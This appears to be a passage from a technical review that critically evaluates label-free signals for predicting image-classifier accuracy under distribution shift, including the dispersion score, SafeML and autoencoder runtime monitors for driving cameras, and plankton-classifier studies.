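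Xie and colleagues conclude that distance is not a reliable substitute for accuracy. But in both of their pairs, the set with the larger distance does have the lower accuracy. The examples are evidence against using these distances for estimation, and they leave open whether the distances can rank sets. The broader results for the same type of network suggest that the Fréchet distance ranks corrupted sets very well. Each cell gives $R^2$, followed by the Spearman correlation:

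| Score, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.858 / 0.964 | 0.837 / 0.972 | 0.826 / 0.971 |
| Average confidence | 0.935 / 0.993 | 0.919 / 0.984 | 0.670 / 0.869 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.946 / 0.994 | 0.921 / 0.984 | 0.751 / 0.945 |
| Dispersion score | 0.987 / 0.990 | 0.951 / 0.985 | 0.977 / 0.986 |

The Spearman correlation for the Fréchet distance is at least 0.96 in every case. Its $R^2$ is lower because the points don't follow a straight line, and the fit is worst where the classifier makes many errors. On TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, the distance has a higher Spearman correlation and a higher $R^2$ than both confidence-based signals. An operator could use the distance reasonably well to decide which of several corrupted feeds to inspect first.

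### The dispersion score

The last row of the table is Xie and colleagues' own method, which measures how far apart the classes lie in the features of the new images and doesn't use the old ones.

They motivate it with a bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the given features. For two classes with frequencies $P_1$ and $P_2$,

$$E_{\text{Bayes}} \le \frac{2P_1P_2}{1 + P_1P_2\,\Delta},$$

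where $\Delta$ measures the separation of the classes relative to their spread. In the earlier Gaussian example, the class centres are 4 standard deviations apart. With the squared distance as $\Delta$, which is then 16, the bound is 10%, while the lowest achievable error is 2.3%. If the centres were only 2 standard deviations apart, $\Delta$ would be 4, the bound 25% and the lowest error 15.9%. Greater separation thus allows a lower error.

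Computing $\Delta$ requires the true classes, so the dispersion score uses the classifier's predictions instead. It groups the $m$ new images by predicted class. With $m_j$ for the number of images in group $j$, $\tilde\mu_j$ for the mean of their features, $\bar\mu$ for the mean over all images and $k$ for the number of classes, the score is

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\|\bar\mu - \tilde\mu_j\|_2^2}{k-1}.$$

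Groups that lie far from the overall mean raise the score, and large groups count for more.

The Gaussian example shows why this can work better than a distance from the old data. The third column gives the sum in the numerator divided by the number of points:

| Change | Fréchet distance | Spread of the predicted groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.07 | 97.7% |
| Every point moves up by 3 | 9 | 4.07 | 97.7% |
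| Every point moves right by 3 | 9 | 1.07 | 57.9% |
| The classes move apart by 3 each | 8.2 | 25.0 | almost 100% |
| The two labels change places | 0 | 4.07 | 2.3% |

The harmless move up leaves the spread unchanged. After the move to the right, the classifier assigns 92% of the points to the right-hand class, and the few that remain on the left lie close to the boundary, so the spread falls to about a quarter. When the classes move apart, the spread and the accuracy both rise, whereas the Fréchet distance is misleading in this case. Exchanging the labels is still undetectable.

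The score changes in this example only because it uses predicted classes. The move to the right doesn't bring the true classes any closer together, so the Bayes error stays at 2.3% and a score based on true labels would not change. The bound alone therefore doesn't explain why the score follows the accuracy of one particular classifier. Xie and colleagues also tried grouping the images with k-means clustering, which doesn't use the classifier's predictions, but this worked less well, especially with many classes. On corrupted photographs, however, true labels did about as well as predicted ones, with an average $R^2$ of 0.970 against 0.972 on CIFAR-10-C. This may be because stronger corruption, judging by the plots, pulls the true classes together, unlike the move to the right.

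The tightness of the groups seems to matter less than the distance between them. Xie and colleagues measured tightness with a compactness score, based on how close images lie to the centre of their own group, and found it largely unrelated to the error. Perhaps corruption sometimes shrinks all the features towards a common centre, which would make the groups both tighter and harder to tell apart.

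The dispersion score's average $R^2$ over three networks was 0.972 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.874 for the Fréchet distance. The dispersion score worked with as few as 50 images. The method with the closest results was ProjNorm, which fine-tunes a network on the new images and measures how far its parameters move. ProjNorm had a higher $R^2$ on CIFAR-100-C, 0.985 against 0.962, but took about 350 seconds per set instead of 10.

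Using the group sizes $m_j$ as weights helps when some classes are rare. On versions of CIFAR-10-C where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the score reached an $R^2$ of 0.959 for a ResNet-18, compared with 0.675 without the weights.

The dispersion score predicts error poorly on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause mistakes. Xie and colleagues fitted a line on CIFAR-10-C and used it to predict the error on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The dispersion score had a mean squared error of 1.359, the worst of five methods; the others ranged from 0.847 to 0.933. The attack moves images into the wrong groups and pushes the groups further apart, so the score rises while accuracy falls. With true labels and normalised features, the mean squared error fell to 0.483.

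The evidence on natural shifts is mixed. Xie and colleagues report that the dispersion score, computed on normalised features, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.853 on Office-Home, compared with 0.601 for the Fréchet distance. The later GdScore paper reports only 0.43 for the dispersion score on the same collection. Normalisation may explain the difference, but if so, the result depends heavily on a choice that an operator would have to make without labels.

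### Severity raises both distance and error

The benchmarks' design partly explains these high correlations. Making a corruption more severe increases both the distance and the error, as in the Gaussian example, so the two can rise together even if the distance contains no information about which type of corruption reduces accuracy the most.

Suppose each step in severity adds 10 to the distance and 5 points to the error, and there are four types of corruption. Two have distances 5 above the average for their severity and two have distances 5 below it. Within each pair, one type has an error 2.5 points above average and the other 2.5 points below. Distance and error are then unrelated at any fixed severity, but their Pearson correlation across all 20 combinations of type and severity is 0.89. An operator could use this distance to tell that fog was getting thicker, but not whether a foggy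 camera or a blurred one needed attention first.

Feature distances rise with corruption severity, though sometimes only slightly. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), the cosine distance between ImageNet-C and the training images, measured in a middle layer of a network, rose from 0.0710 at severity 1 to 0.0735 at severity 5.

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, checked how much of a correlation remains when they hold severity fixed. Their paper is mainly about adapting networks to corrupted images, but an appendix relates the movement of a network's internal features to its error. The network, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, divides a picture into patches and processes them in 12 successive blocks. They average the features over all patches at the input and after each block. This gives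 13 vectors per image, which they call its hidden trajectory.

Let $h_l(x_i)$ be the vector at position $l$ for clean image $x_i$, and let $x_i'$ be the corrupted version of the same image. The relative drift at this position is

$$\delta_l = \frac{\sum_i \|h_l(x_i') - h_l(x_i)\|_2}{\sum_i \|h_l(x_i)\|_2}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the average movement is half the average length of a clean vector. Dividing by this length makes the positions comparable, since features can be much larger in some blocks than in others. The mean of $\delta_l$ over the 13 positions is the drift for one type of corruption at one severity. Sabour and colleagues compared this drift with the error rate for all 75 combinations of type and severity.

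To remove the effect of severity, they subtracted the mean drift and mean error of the 15 corruption types at each severity from the individual values. They also calculated a Spearman correlation that controls for severity.

| Correlation between drift and error | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all 75 combinations | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Spearman, all 75 combinations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
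| Pearson within a single severity | 0.52 to 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Pearson, severity removed | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Spearman, severity removed | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 95% interval for Pearson, severity removed | 0.19 to 0.77 | 0.39 to 0.83 |

On ImageNet-C the drop in correlation from 0.78 to 0.53 is substantial. The share of the variation in error that a straight line accounts for, which is the correlation squared, falls from 61% to 28% on ImageNet-C and from 53% to 40% on CIFAR-100-C. But severity doesn't explain the whole relation. When Sabour and colleagues randomly reassigned the drift values among corruption types, keeping each type's five severities together, correlations as strong as the observed ones came up less than 1% of the time.

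Whether to remove the effect of severity from the correlation depends on the use. When a single camera's lens is slowly fogging, the type of fault stays the same and the operator wants to know how bad it has become, so a statistic that follows severity is useful. An operator whose cameras have different faults has to compare types, and the correlation with severity removed is the better guide. Even then, severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, the same kind of network scored 77.6% on brightened photographs and 32.6% on photographs with reduced contrast.

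The five severities of one corruption also don't provide independent evidence. Fog at severity 3 and fog at severity 4 change the same photographs in nearly the same way, and a network that copes well with one will probably cope well with the other. Sabour and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole corruption types, keeping all five severities together. For the ImageNet-C correlation with severity removed, this gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.77. The usual formula, treating the 75 combinations as independent, would give a much narrower interval of 0.34 to 0.68. At a correlation of 0.19, drift accounts for only 4% of the variation in error.

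The $R^2$ values for the dispersion score and the Fréchet distance come from benchmarks built in the same way, and Xie and colleagues did not remove the effect of severity from them. The values may still show which of two methods is better on these benchmarks, but they probably overstate how well either would handle a new type of corruption. Techapanurak and Okatani's design is stronger here because it keeps all severities of a corruption type on the same side of the split. With a random split of the 95 sets, a conversion fitted on fog at severity 3 could be tested on fog at severity 4.

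Drift also benefits from comparing each corrupted image with its own clean original. The operator of a camera in use can't do this, because the old and new pictures show different scenes. Drift is therefore not a shift statistic in the sense used here, and a distance between unpaired sets of images could be worse at predicting accuracy loss.

### Confidence and the spread of predictions

The alternative is to use the network's outputs. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, the 2025 study from which the previous section took the nuclear norm, compared 12 output-based signals on corrupted images, and none of the signals measures a distance between two sets of images.

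Six signals measure confidence, two measure dispersity (how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes), and four, including the nuclear norm, combine both. One of the dispersity signals is the class transport distance, which compares how often the network predicts each class with equal class frequencies. The table gives $R^2$ between signal and accuracy, averaged over three to five networks:

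| Test sets | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence | Class transport distance | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| CUB-200 (bird species), corrupted | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet-3D | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.875 | 0.975 |

ImageNet-3D uses depth information to make six corruptions, including fog, flash and camera motion, more realistic. Thresholded confidence did best there, but the nuclear norm is much more consistent. The mean result for average confidence on ImageNet-C masks a failure on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, where its $R^2$ was 0.543 and the nuclear norm's was 0.967. On ImageNet-3D, average confidence had an $R^2$ of 0.969 for the same type of network. A network's confidence may therefore be informative on one family of corruptions but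 much less so on another.

Dispersity helps because a network that classifies shifted images poorly often assigns too many of them to a few classes, sometimes with high confidence. The move to the right in the Gaussian example has this effect.

The benchmarks also favour dispersity. If the original test set has equal numbers of each class, every corrupted set does too, so any imbalance in the predictions must come from mistakes. In the tests with unequal classes, the two signals based only on dispersity correlated poorly with accuracy at every level of imbalance, while the nuclear norm became less reliable only under strong imbalance.

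On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found a mean absolute error of 4.9 points for average thresholded confidence and 9.1 for average confidence. Replacing confidence in the thresholded method with a score for how stable a prediction is under small image changes raised the error to 12.4 points. The paper also found that pooling results over all corruptions hides differences between families of corruption.

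These signals require the full list of class probabilities for each image, which some commercial systems don't provide. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* also notes that the approach doesn't carry over directly to object detectors, because they output a varying number of boxes with positions instead of one set of class probabilities per image.

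## Runtime monitors for driving cameras

A runtime monitor must estimate within seconds, from a stream of camera images, whether a car's image model is still reliable. Researchers at the University of Hull and Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed SafeML, which does this using a statistical distance. A group at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen built a similar monitor around a network that reconstructs images. Both groups report that their distance tracks accuracy, but their experiments support this less well than their summaries suggest.

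### How SafeML works

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Engineers train a classifier on trusted, labelled data and check its accuracy.
2. For every class and every feature, they store the empirical cumulative distribution function of the training data.
3. In operation, the monitor collects incoming samples in a buffer. Nobody has labelled them, so it sorts them by the class that the classifier predicts.
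4. It computes the distance between each buffered distribution and the stored one for the same class and feature.
5. It compares the distance with a threshold. If the distance is small, the system accepts the predictions. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more data, and if it is far too large, a human takes over.

SafeML uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Wasserstein distances defined earlier. It also uses the Kuiper distance, which adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. Later versions include the Cramér-von Mises distance.

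Sorting by predicted class makes the result depend partly on the classifier, even if the features are plain pixels. If the classifier puts many trucks in the "car" group, that group no longer looks like the stored cars. But the distance still reacts to harmless changes. In the Gaussian example, the harmless move up gives a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.87 on the second coordinate in both predicted groups. The move to the right, which lowers accuracy by 40 points, gives distances on the first coordinate of only 0.45 for the points classified as right and 0.70 for those classified as left.

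SafeML's theoretical argument starts from a real link between distance and accuracy. For one feature and two equally common classes, the best threshold classifier has an accuracy of $(1+Z)/2$ if one class mostly has lower values than the other, where $Z$ is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the classes. In the Gaussian example, $Z$ is 0.954 on the first coordinate, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%. However, the monitor measures the distance between the old and new versions of the same class. The derivation doesn't show how that distance relates to accuracy, so the relation has to come from experiments.

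### Evidence from toy data and network traffic

The 2020 experiments use no images. Some use toy datasets with two features and two classes. In one of these, XOR, no straight line separates the classes, and a linear classifier averaged 59.1% accuracy. The accuracy estimates from the five cumulative-distribution distances ranged from 75.5% to 98.6%. For four more flexible classifiers, with true averages of 98.7% to 99.8%, the estimates ranged from 91% to 99.7%. The estimates were fairly close for the good classifiers but at least 16 points too high for the poor one, and overestimating accuracy is the dangerous error for a safety monitor.

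The larger experiment used CICIDS2017, a collection of simulated network traffic with several kinds of cyberattack. Aslansefat and colleagues split a day's traffic at random 100 times, used 70% to develop the classifiers, and compared distance with accuracy on the rest. Judging by box plots, the Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best on Wednesday's attacks. A random split keeps the two parts similar, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the traffic changes.

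The paper reports Pearson correlations between the distances and the numbers of the classes, not between the distances and accuracy. These correlations show that different kinds of traffic have different distributions. Later work nevertheless cites the paper for a correlation with performance. One example is *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022), which extends SafeML to time-series forecasting. The paper itself calls its findings preliminary and notes that some classifiers tolerate a certain amount of shift, which limits what the distances can show.

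### Evidence from traffic signs

In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021) applied the method to images and called this version SafeML II. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 kinds of sign, and a small convolutional network that classified 98% of the test images correctly. They reduced every picture to 30 by 30 pixels and treated each pixel in each colour channel as a separate feature, giving 2,700 distances per class.

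With so many distances, some will be large by chance. SafeML II therefore resamples the data 1,000 times to obtain a p-value for each distance and discards distances with a p-value of 0.05 or more. About 5% of the 2,700 comparisons, or 135, would still pass if nothing had changed.

The network correctly classified 435 of 450 test images of the 60 km/h speed limit sign. The team compared the 15 misclassified images with the training images and found the largest differences in the middle of the sign. But an operating monitor couldn't pick out the misclassified images. Its buffer would contain mostly correct predictions, so the few mistakes would affect the distance much less.

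The comparison with accuracy covers five kinds of sign that matter for safety. Accuracy estimates from the Wasserstein distance were the closest for three of them. The Anderson-Darling distance did better for the crossroads sign, and a statistical confidence bound on the accuracy did better for the yield sign. Without the p-value filter, the Wasserstein distance did not track changes in accuracy. Aslansefat and colleagues write that the distances are "always correlated with accuracy", but their evidence is five classes from an ordinary test set. The images had no added fog or dirt, so the experiment can't show how much a given shift lowers accuracy.

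They also mention two practical limits. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel requires them to be aligned, which is reasonable for cropped signs but not for whole street scenes. The monitor also has to fill a buffer first, so it may react too late to a sudden change.

### Buffer size and threshold

SafeML's documentation gives no buffer size or confidence threshold that is safe for every system, and leaves both to each system's designers. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose them in *Keep your Distance*. Most of their experiment took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The classifiers' task was to judge from driving data whether the simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous, not to recognise images.

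Farhad and colleagues chose the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. In a standard test, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many samples. The largest number needed for any driver profile was 91. They applied a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 records per second.

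Collecting 120 consecutive records at 30 per second takes four seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres. A standard power analysis also assumes independent samples, but records taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so the buffer probably contains much less information than the analysis assumes. Spreading the samples over a longer period would help, but it would delay the alarm further.

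To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues measured how far the misclassified test samples lay from a sample of the training data. Misclassified samples were about three to five times as far away as correctly classified ones. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083 for wrong predictions and 0.019 for right ones. Because there were far fewer wrong predictions, they repeated the comparison with the same number of samples from each group. The misclassified group was still further away at every sample size, but its distance grew as they added samples. A threshold chosen for one buffer size therefore can't simply be used with another. Techapanurak and Okatani's results on webcam and camera pictures suggested the same problem for the proxy A-distance.

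The threshold started at the distance of the misclassified samples and rose in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. For the Wasserstein distance, each step added about 4.5%. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more bad batches. With the moderate driver, a suitable threshold was found for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. With the dangerous driver, the trade-off was much worse.

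Even the good result comes from an easy test. A batch counted as bad only if all 120 predictions were wrong, and as good if 80% were right. The experiment didn't test the smaller drops in accuracy that an operator would care about, such as from 95% to 80% or from 80% to 60%.

*Keep your Distance* also returned to traffic signs, using features from the network's last layer. The network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so Farhad and colleagues removed one kind of sign from the training data. This lowered accuracy to 97.5%. With a suitable threshold, the distance then completely separated correct from incorrect predictions. But most of the incorrect predictions were on pictures of the missing sign, so the result mainly shows that the distance can detect an unfamiliar class. It is much weaker evidence about familiar signs in bad weather.

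### Later extensions of SafeML

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no alarm with a continuous score, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* demonstrates the score on traffic signs. Such a score is more useful to a car that can slow down a little instead of stopping, but its relation to the error rate still has to be tested.

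Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected SafeML to a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that describes the state of a whole system. They simulated a platoon of vehicles in which each follower keeps a set distance from the one ahead. The network combines the predicted speed limit and SafeML's output with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the others and the quality of its sensors. When speed and distance were both acceptable, a SafeML alarm raised the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%, and the system switched to a fallback mode.

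One version of SafeML tests each picture on its own, which avoids the delay of filling a buffer. It compares the picture's colour values with those of the training images for the predicted class and raises an alarm if the p-value in any colour channel is below 0.01. This may make the test too sensitive. One picture usually has a narrower range of brightness than hundreds of pictures pooled together, so even a correctly classified sign could easily look unusual.

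Arshadizadeh and colleagues mainly tested signs that the network had misclassified, so their results don't give a general false-alarm rate. The network had classified the sign correctly in two of the eight listed cases with an alarm. The researchers accept these false alarms because the fallback is safe, and they also report that SafeML occasionally missed an error. *Q-SafeML* (2025), an extension to quantum machine learning, still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

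In a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) trained the object detector YOLOv5 on simulated street scenes from CARLA. They found that the Euclidean distance between features from its hidden layers correlated negatively with detection performance. Their images included other simulated towns, pictures with two kinds of artificial noise, and unrelated pictures of animals. A correlation across such different groups doesn't guarantee that the distance can rank ordinary street scenes by difficulty, and the thesis includes no test on real roads.

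### Monitoring segmentation with an autoencoder

In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) tested their monitor on real street scenes and on a network that segments whole images. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller code and then reconstructs it. They trained it on the same pictures as the segmentation network, without labels. They expected the autoencoder to reconstruct unfamiliar pictures less well, and the segmentation network to have trouble with the same pictures.

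They measured the quality of each reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between original and reconstructed pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A fall of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. On its own training pictures, one autoencoder averaged 29.55 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels per pixel. On pictures from another dataset it averaged 20.13 dB, or about 25 levels.

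The monitor stores a histogram of these values for the training pictures, builds another from a batch of incoming pictures, and computes the earth mover's distance between them in dB. Here, this is the same as the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance.

The experiment used three driving datasets: Cityscapes from German cities, Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD) from the United States, and 200 pictures from KITTI, recorded in and around one German city. The team trained one pair of networks on Cityscapes and another on BDD. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), here the overlap between predicted and true pixels, averaged over the classes. The losses below are in percentage points, relative to each network's own training set:

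| Pictures | Cityscapes networks: distance | Loss of mIoU | BDD networks: distance | Loss of mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 0 dB | 0 | 0.68 dB | 8.3 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 1.31 dB | 14.5 | 0.74 dB | 9.9 |
| BDD, training | 8.53 dB | 58.1 | 0 dB | 0 |
| BDD, validation | 8.29 dB | 54.5 | 0.51 dB | 4.8 |
| KITTI | 9.41 dB | 30.1 | 3.77 dB | 9.7 |

Löhdefink and colleagues report Kendall's rank correlations of 0.6 for the Cityscapes networks and 0.8 for the BDD networks, and call the relation strong. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Each value comes from only five image sets, including the training set, where distance and loss are zero by definition. Without the training set, the correlations fall to 0.33 and 0.67. If the order of the other four sets were random,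 correlations at least as high as the reported ones would occur 38% and 17% of the time.

KITTI accounts for all the disagreements between the rankings by distance and by accuracy loss. It has the largest distance for both pairs of networks, yet the Cityscapes network lost far less accuracy on it than on BDD. For the BDD network, KITTI was five times as far away as the Cityscapes validation set, but accuracy fell slightly less on it. The relationship between distance and loss also differs between the two networks, since 1.31 dB went with a loss of 14.5 points for one and 3.77 dB with a loss of 9.7 points for the other.

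The histograms added almost nothing beyond the average PSNR in this experiment. Every earth mover's distance in the table equals the difference in average PSNR to within about 0.01 dB, as happens when one distribution lies almost entirely to one side of the other. The average PSNR therefore gave the same two rank correlations. Löhdefink and colleagues still prefer the histograms because they expect histograms to be less sensitive to single unusual pictures, but their datasets don't show this advantage.

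They conclude that reconstruction is more sensitive to shift than segmentation, and they limit the monitor to a "functional scope" within which they expect distance and loss to have the same rank order. Beyond it, the monitor only reports that the pictures are out of domain. They set the limit at twice the distance of the validation set from the same source, which is 2.62 dB for the Cityscapes networks and 1.02 dB for the BDD networks.

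This limit excludes KITTI in both cases and so removes every disagreement, but the idea for it came from the same data. For the Cityscapes networks, only the two Cityscapes sets remain within the scope. For the BDD networks, four sets remain, in perfect order, with losses of up to 9.9 points. An operator could not use this monitor to distinguish a 30-point loss in a new city from a 58-point loss.

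### Foundation models and task errors

Newer monitors replace the autoencoder with a vision foundation model. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four such models, including CLIP and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. They fitted a probability distribution to each model's features for familiar street scenes. A new picture gets a low score if its features are unlikely under that distribution. The method scores each picture on its own, so it needs no buffer.

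Most of the benchmark tests whether the monitors recognise shifted scenes. Keser and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures, then count how many shifted ones it also accepts. The best version, which used Grounding DINO, accepted none of the pictures with dense artificial fog, 36% of those with light fog, and 35% of those with real rain. These results don't measure how well a driving system would have handled the accepted or rejected pictures.

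One experiment did look at task errors. Keser and colleagues took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from India. They ranked the Indian pictures by familiarity and discarded the least familiar ones. The table gives the mIoU on the rest:

| Pictures kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
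| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

The scores rise at every step for all three networks, so familiarity gives some information about segmentation errors. But the system has to reject three quarters of the pictures to gain 4 to 6 points. The experiment also doesn't test a filter based on the networks' own confidence, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

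In the recognition test, the same monitor rejected all of the Indian pictures at the usual threshold, although the networks did considerably better on some than on others. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for monitoring safety properties directly, because a shift doesn't always lead to failure. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends using feature distances as a warning sign, and delayed or carefully selected labels to measure actual performance.

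In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested novelty scores directly against task errors. They computed the scores from the driving models' own internal features instead of a foundation model's. One model, LaneSegNet, draws a map of the lanes from seven cameras, and a frame counts as a failure if the matched lanes are off by more than 0.5 metres on average. The other, VAD, plans the car's path, and it fails if the planned path is on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or causes a collision that the human's path avoids.

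They compared the novelty scores with small networks trained to predict these failures from labelled examples. The table gives each monitor's AUC for telling failures from successes, where 0.5 again means guessing:

| Monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of internal features | 0.64–0.73 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Trained on internal features | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Trained on outputs (for VAD, also the car's motion and driving command) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
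| Trained on both | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Novelty was moderately useful for predicting failures in lane mapping but hardly better than chance for planning, even though a trained monitor could predict many of the planning failures from another set of internal features. The monitors that used only the outputs and the car's state performed best, and adding internal features gave no clear improvement. Rejecting the riskiest 20% of VAD's frames with this kind of monitor lowered the failure rate from 31% to 17%.

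Unlike a purely label-free method, the trained monitors need labelled failures. Advani and colleagues also used ordinary validation frames from the same datasets as the training data. They found that unusual frames are not necessarily difficult, but novelty might predict failures better after a large change in weather or location.

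## Plankton and medical images collected under new conditions

Real distribution shifts occur in plankton and medical imaging when seasons change the plankton in a lake, hospitals admit patients with a new disease, or a laboratory buys a different scanner. For these shifts, the best evidence that accuracy falls as distance from the training images grows comes from plankton studies. The medical studies mostly suggest otherwise.

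### Ten days in a Swiss lake

*Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers for pictures taken by an underwater camera in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. To help biologists count plankton, a classifier sorts each picture into one of 35 classes, which include species, dirt and "unknown". The team trained its classifiers on 29,499 labelled images. For the test, they chose ten other days at random, avoiding major algal blooms, and labelled up to 1,000 pictures from each day. They call each day's set a test cell.

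The accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, fell from 92% on ordinary test images to 77% on images from the ten days, even though the camera, its depth and its location never changed.

Changes in class frequency explain little of this loss. Chen and colleagues estimated what MobileNet's accuracy would have been on the new days if only the class frequencies had changed (label shift). They took the share of each class that it recognised on the ordinary test images and weighted these shares by the new frequencies. The actual accuracy was consistently lower than this estimate, by about as much as the whole loss. Organisms of the same class must therefore have looked different on the new days. Cropping and blur, the most obvious possible changes, don't explain the difference, because cropped and blurred pictures were about as common as before.

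To measure the change in appearance, the team described every image by 67 hand-defined features, such as size, roundness and colour. They combined these into a smaller number of uncorrelated components, made a histogram of each component, and compared old and new histograms by the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of old and new images in bin $i$. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap. If a histogram has two bins and the share in the first rises from 50% to 80%, the distance is 0.23. Chen and colleagues computed the distance separately for each class, then averaged over components and classes. The distance doesn't depend on the model under test, because the classifiers take pixels as input and don't use the 67 features.

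Across the ten cells, F1 and accuracy both dropped more as the distance from the training images grew, and the drop in F1 followed the distance more closely. Chen and colleagues describe the correlation as visible but give no coefficient. They also tried the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and feature the Hellinger distance because it correlated best. With only ten cells, picking the best of three distances probably makes the relation look a little stronger than it is.

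Small classes may also make the distance look more predictive than it is. A histogram of a dozen images is noisy, which tends to raise the distance even if nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues point out that F1 also tends to be artificially low for classes with very few images. Rare classes could therefore produce both a large distance and a large F1 drop without any shift. The team left out classes with fewer than 10 images in a cell, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

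### Why no single feature explained the loss

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 67 features and fitted a line to the F1 drop against the distance. No line was much steeper than all the others, which suggests that no single feature was behind most of the loss. The features with the steepest lines were a mixture of those for colour, shape, size, blur and orientation.

One reason is that the features overlap. For example, a larger organism has both a greater height and a greater area. Chen and colleagues also suspect that ten small cells are too few to estimate the slopes precisely. A steep line doesn't prove that a feature causes the errors. Variation in colour saturation had one of the steepest lines, but matching the colours of the new images to those of the training images didn't improve the classifier's performance.

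Training on images with random changes in colour, blur, shape and size did help. The team's final model combines this training with three vision transformers and averages their predictions over rotated copies of each picture. It reached 83% on the ten days, but the team had used those same days to choose the model. Its F1 score fell less for a given distance than MobileNet's. A formula fitted on MobileNet to predict the loss from the distance would therefore have overestimated the new model's loss, even in the same lake.

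### The plankton distance without labels

The distance in the main result needs labels, so it is not a shift statistic in the sense used here. Comparing new images of water fleas with old ones requires someone to identify the water fleas in the new images. An operator without labels would have to sort the new images by predicted class, as SafeML does.

Chen and colleagues also computed a label-free version of the distance that pools all classes. In the main text, they write that it works "reasonably well" for the F1 drop but not for the accuracy drop. In the appendix, however, they write that neither drop correlates well with it. They still offer a rough estimate there that a distance of about 0.12 would suggest an F1 drop of around 10%, but add that confident estimates would take more work and more data.

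Pooling the classes mixes changes in how each class looks with changes in how often it appears. A day dominated by one easily recognised class can lie far from the training set and still have high accuracy. Something like this happened in the tenth cell, where most images showed filaments. MobileNet recognises filaments well, so its accuracy was high, while its F1 score was low because the other classes had so few images.

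An earlier plankton study by González and colleagues (2017) compared 60 sampling days. According to Chen and colleagues, it found only a weak correlation between the Hellinger distance and accuracy. The classifiers used the same features as the distance, which should have made the correlation stronger.

Average confidence also fell as the Hellinger distance grew, and the final model was more accurate on the days when it was more confident. Confidence is also useful for single pictures. When the model left unclassified every picture on which its confidence was below 0.9, it still classified 63% of all the pictures. Precision, averaged over classes, rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but recall fell from 0.82 to 0.64.

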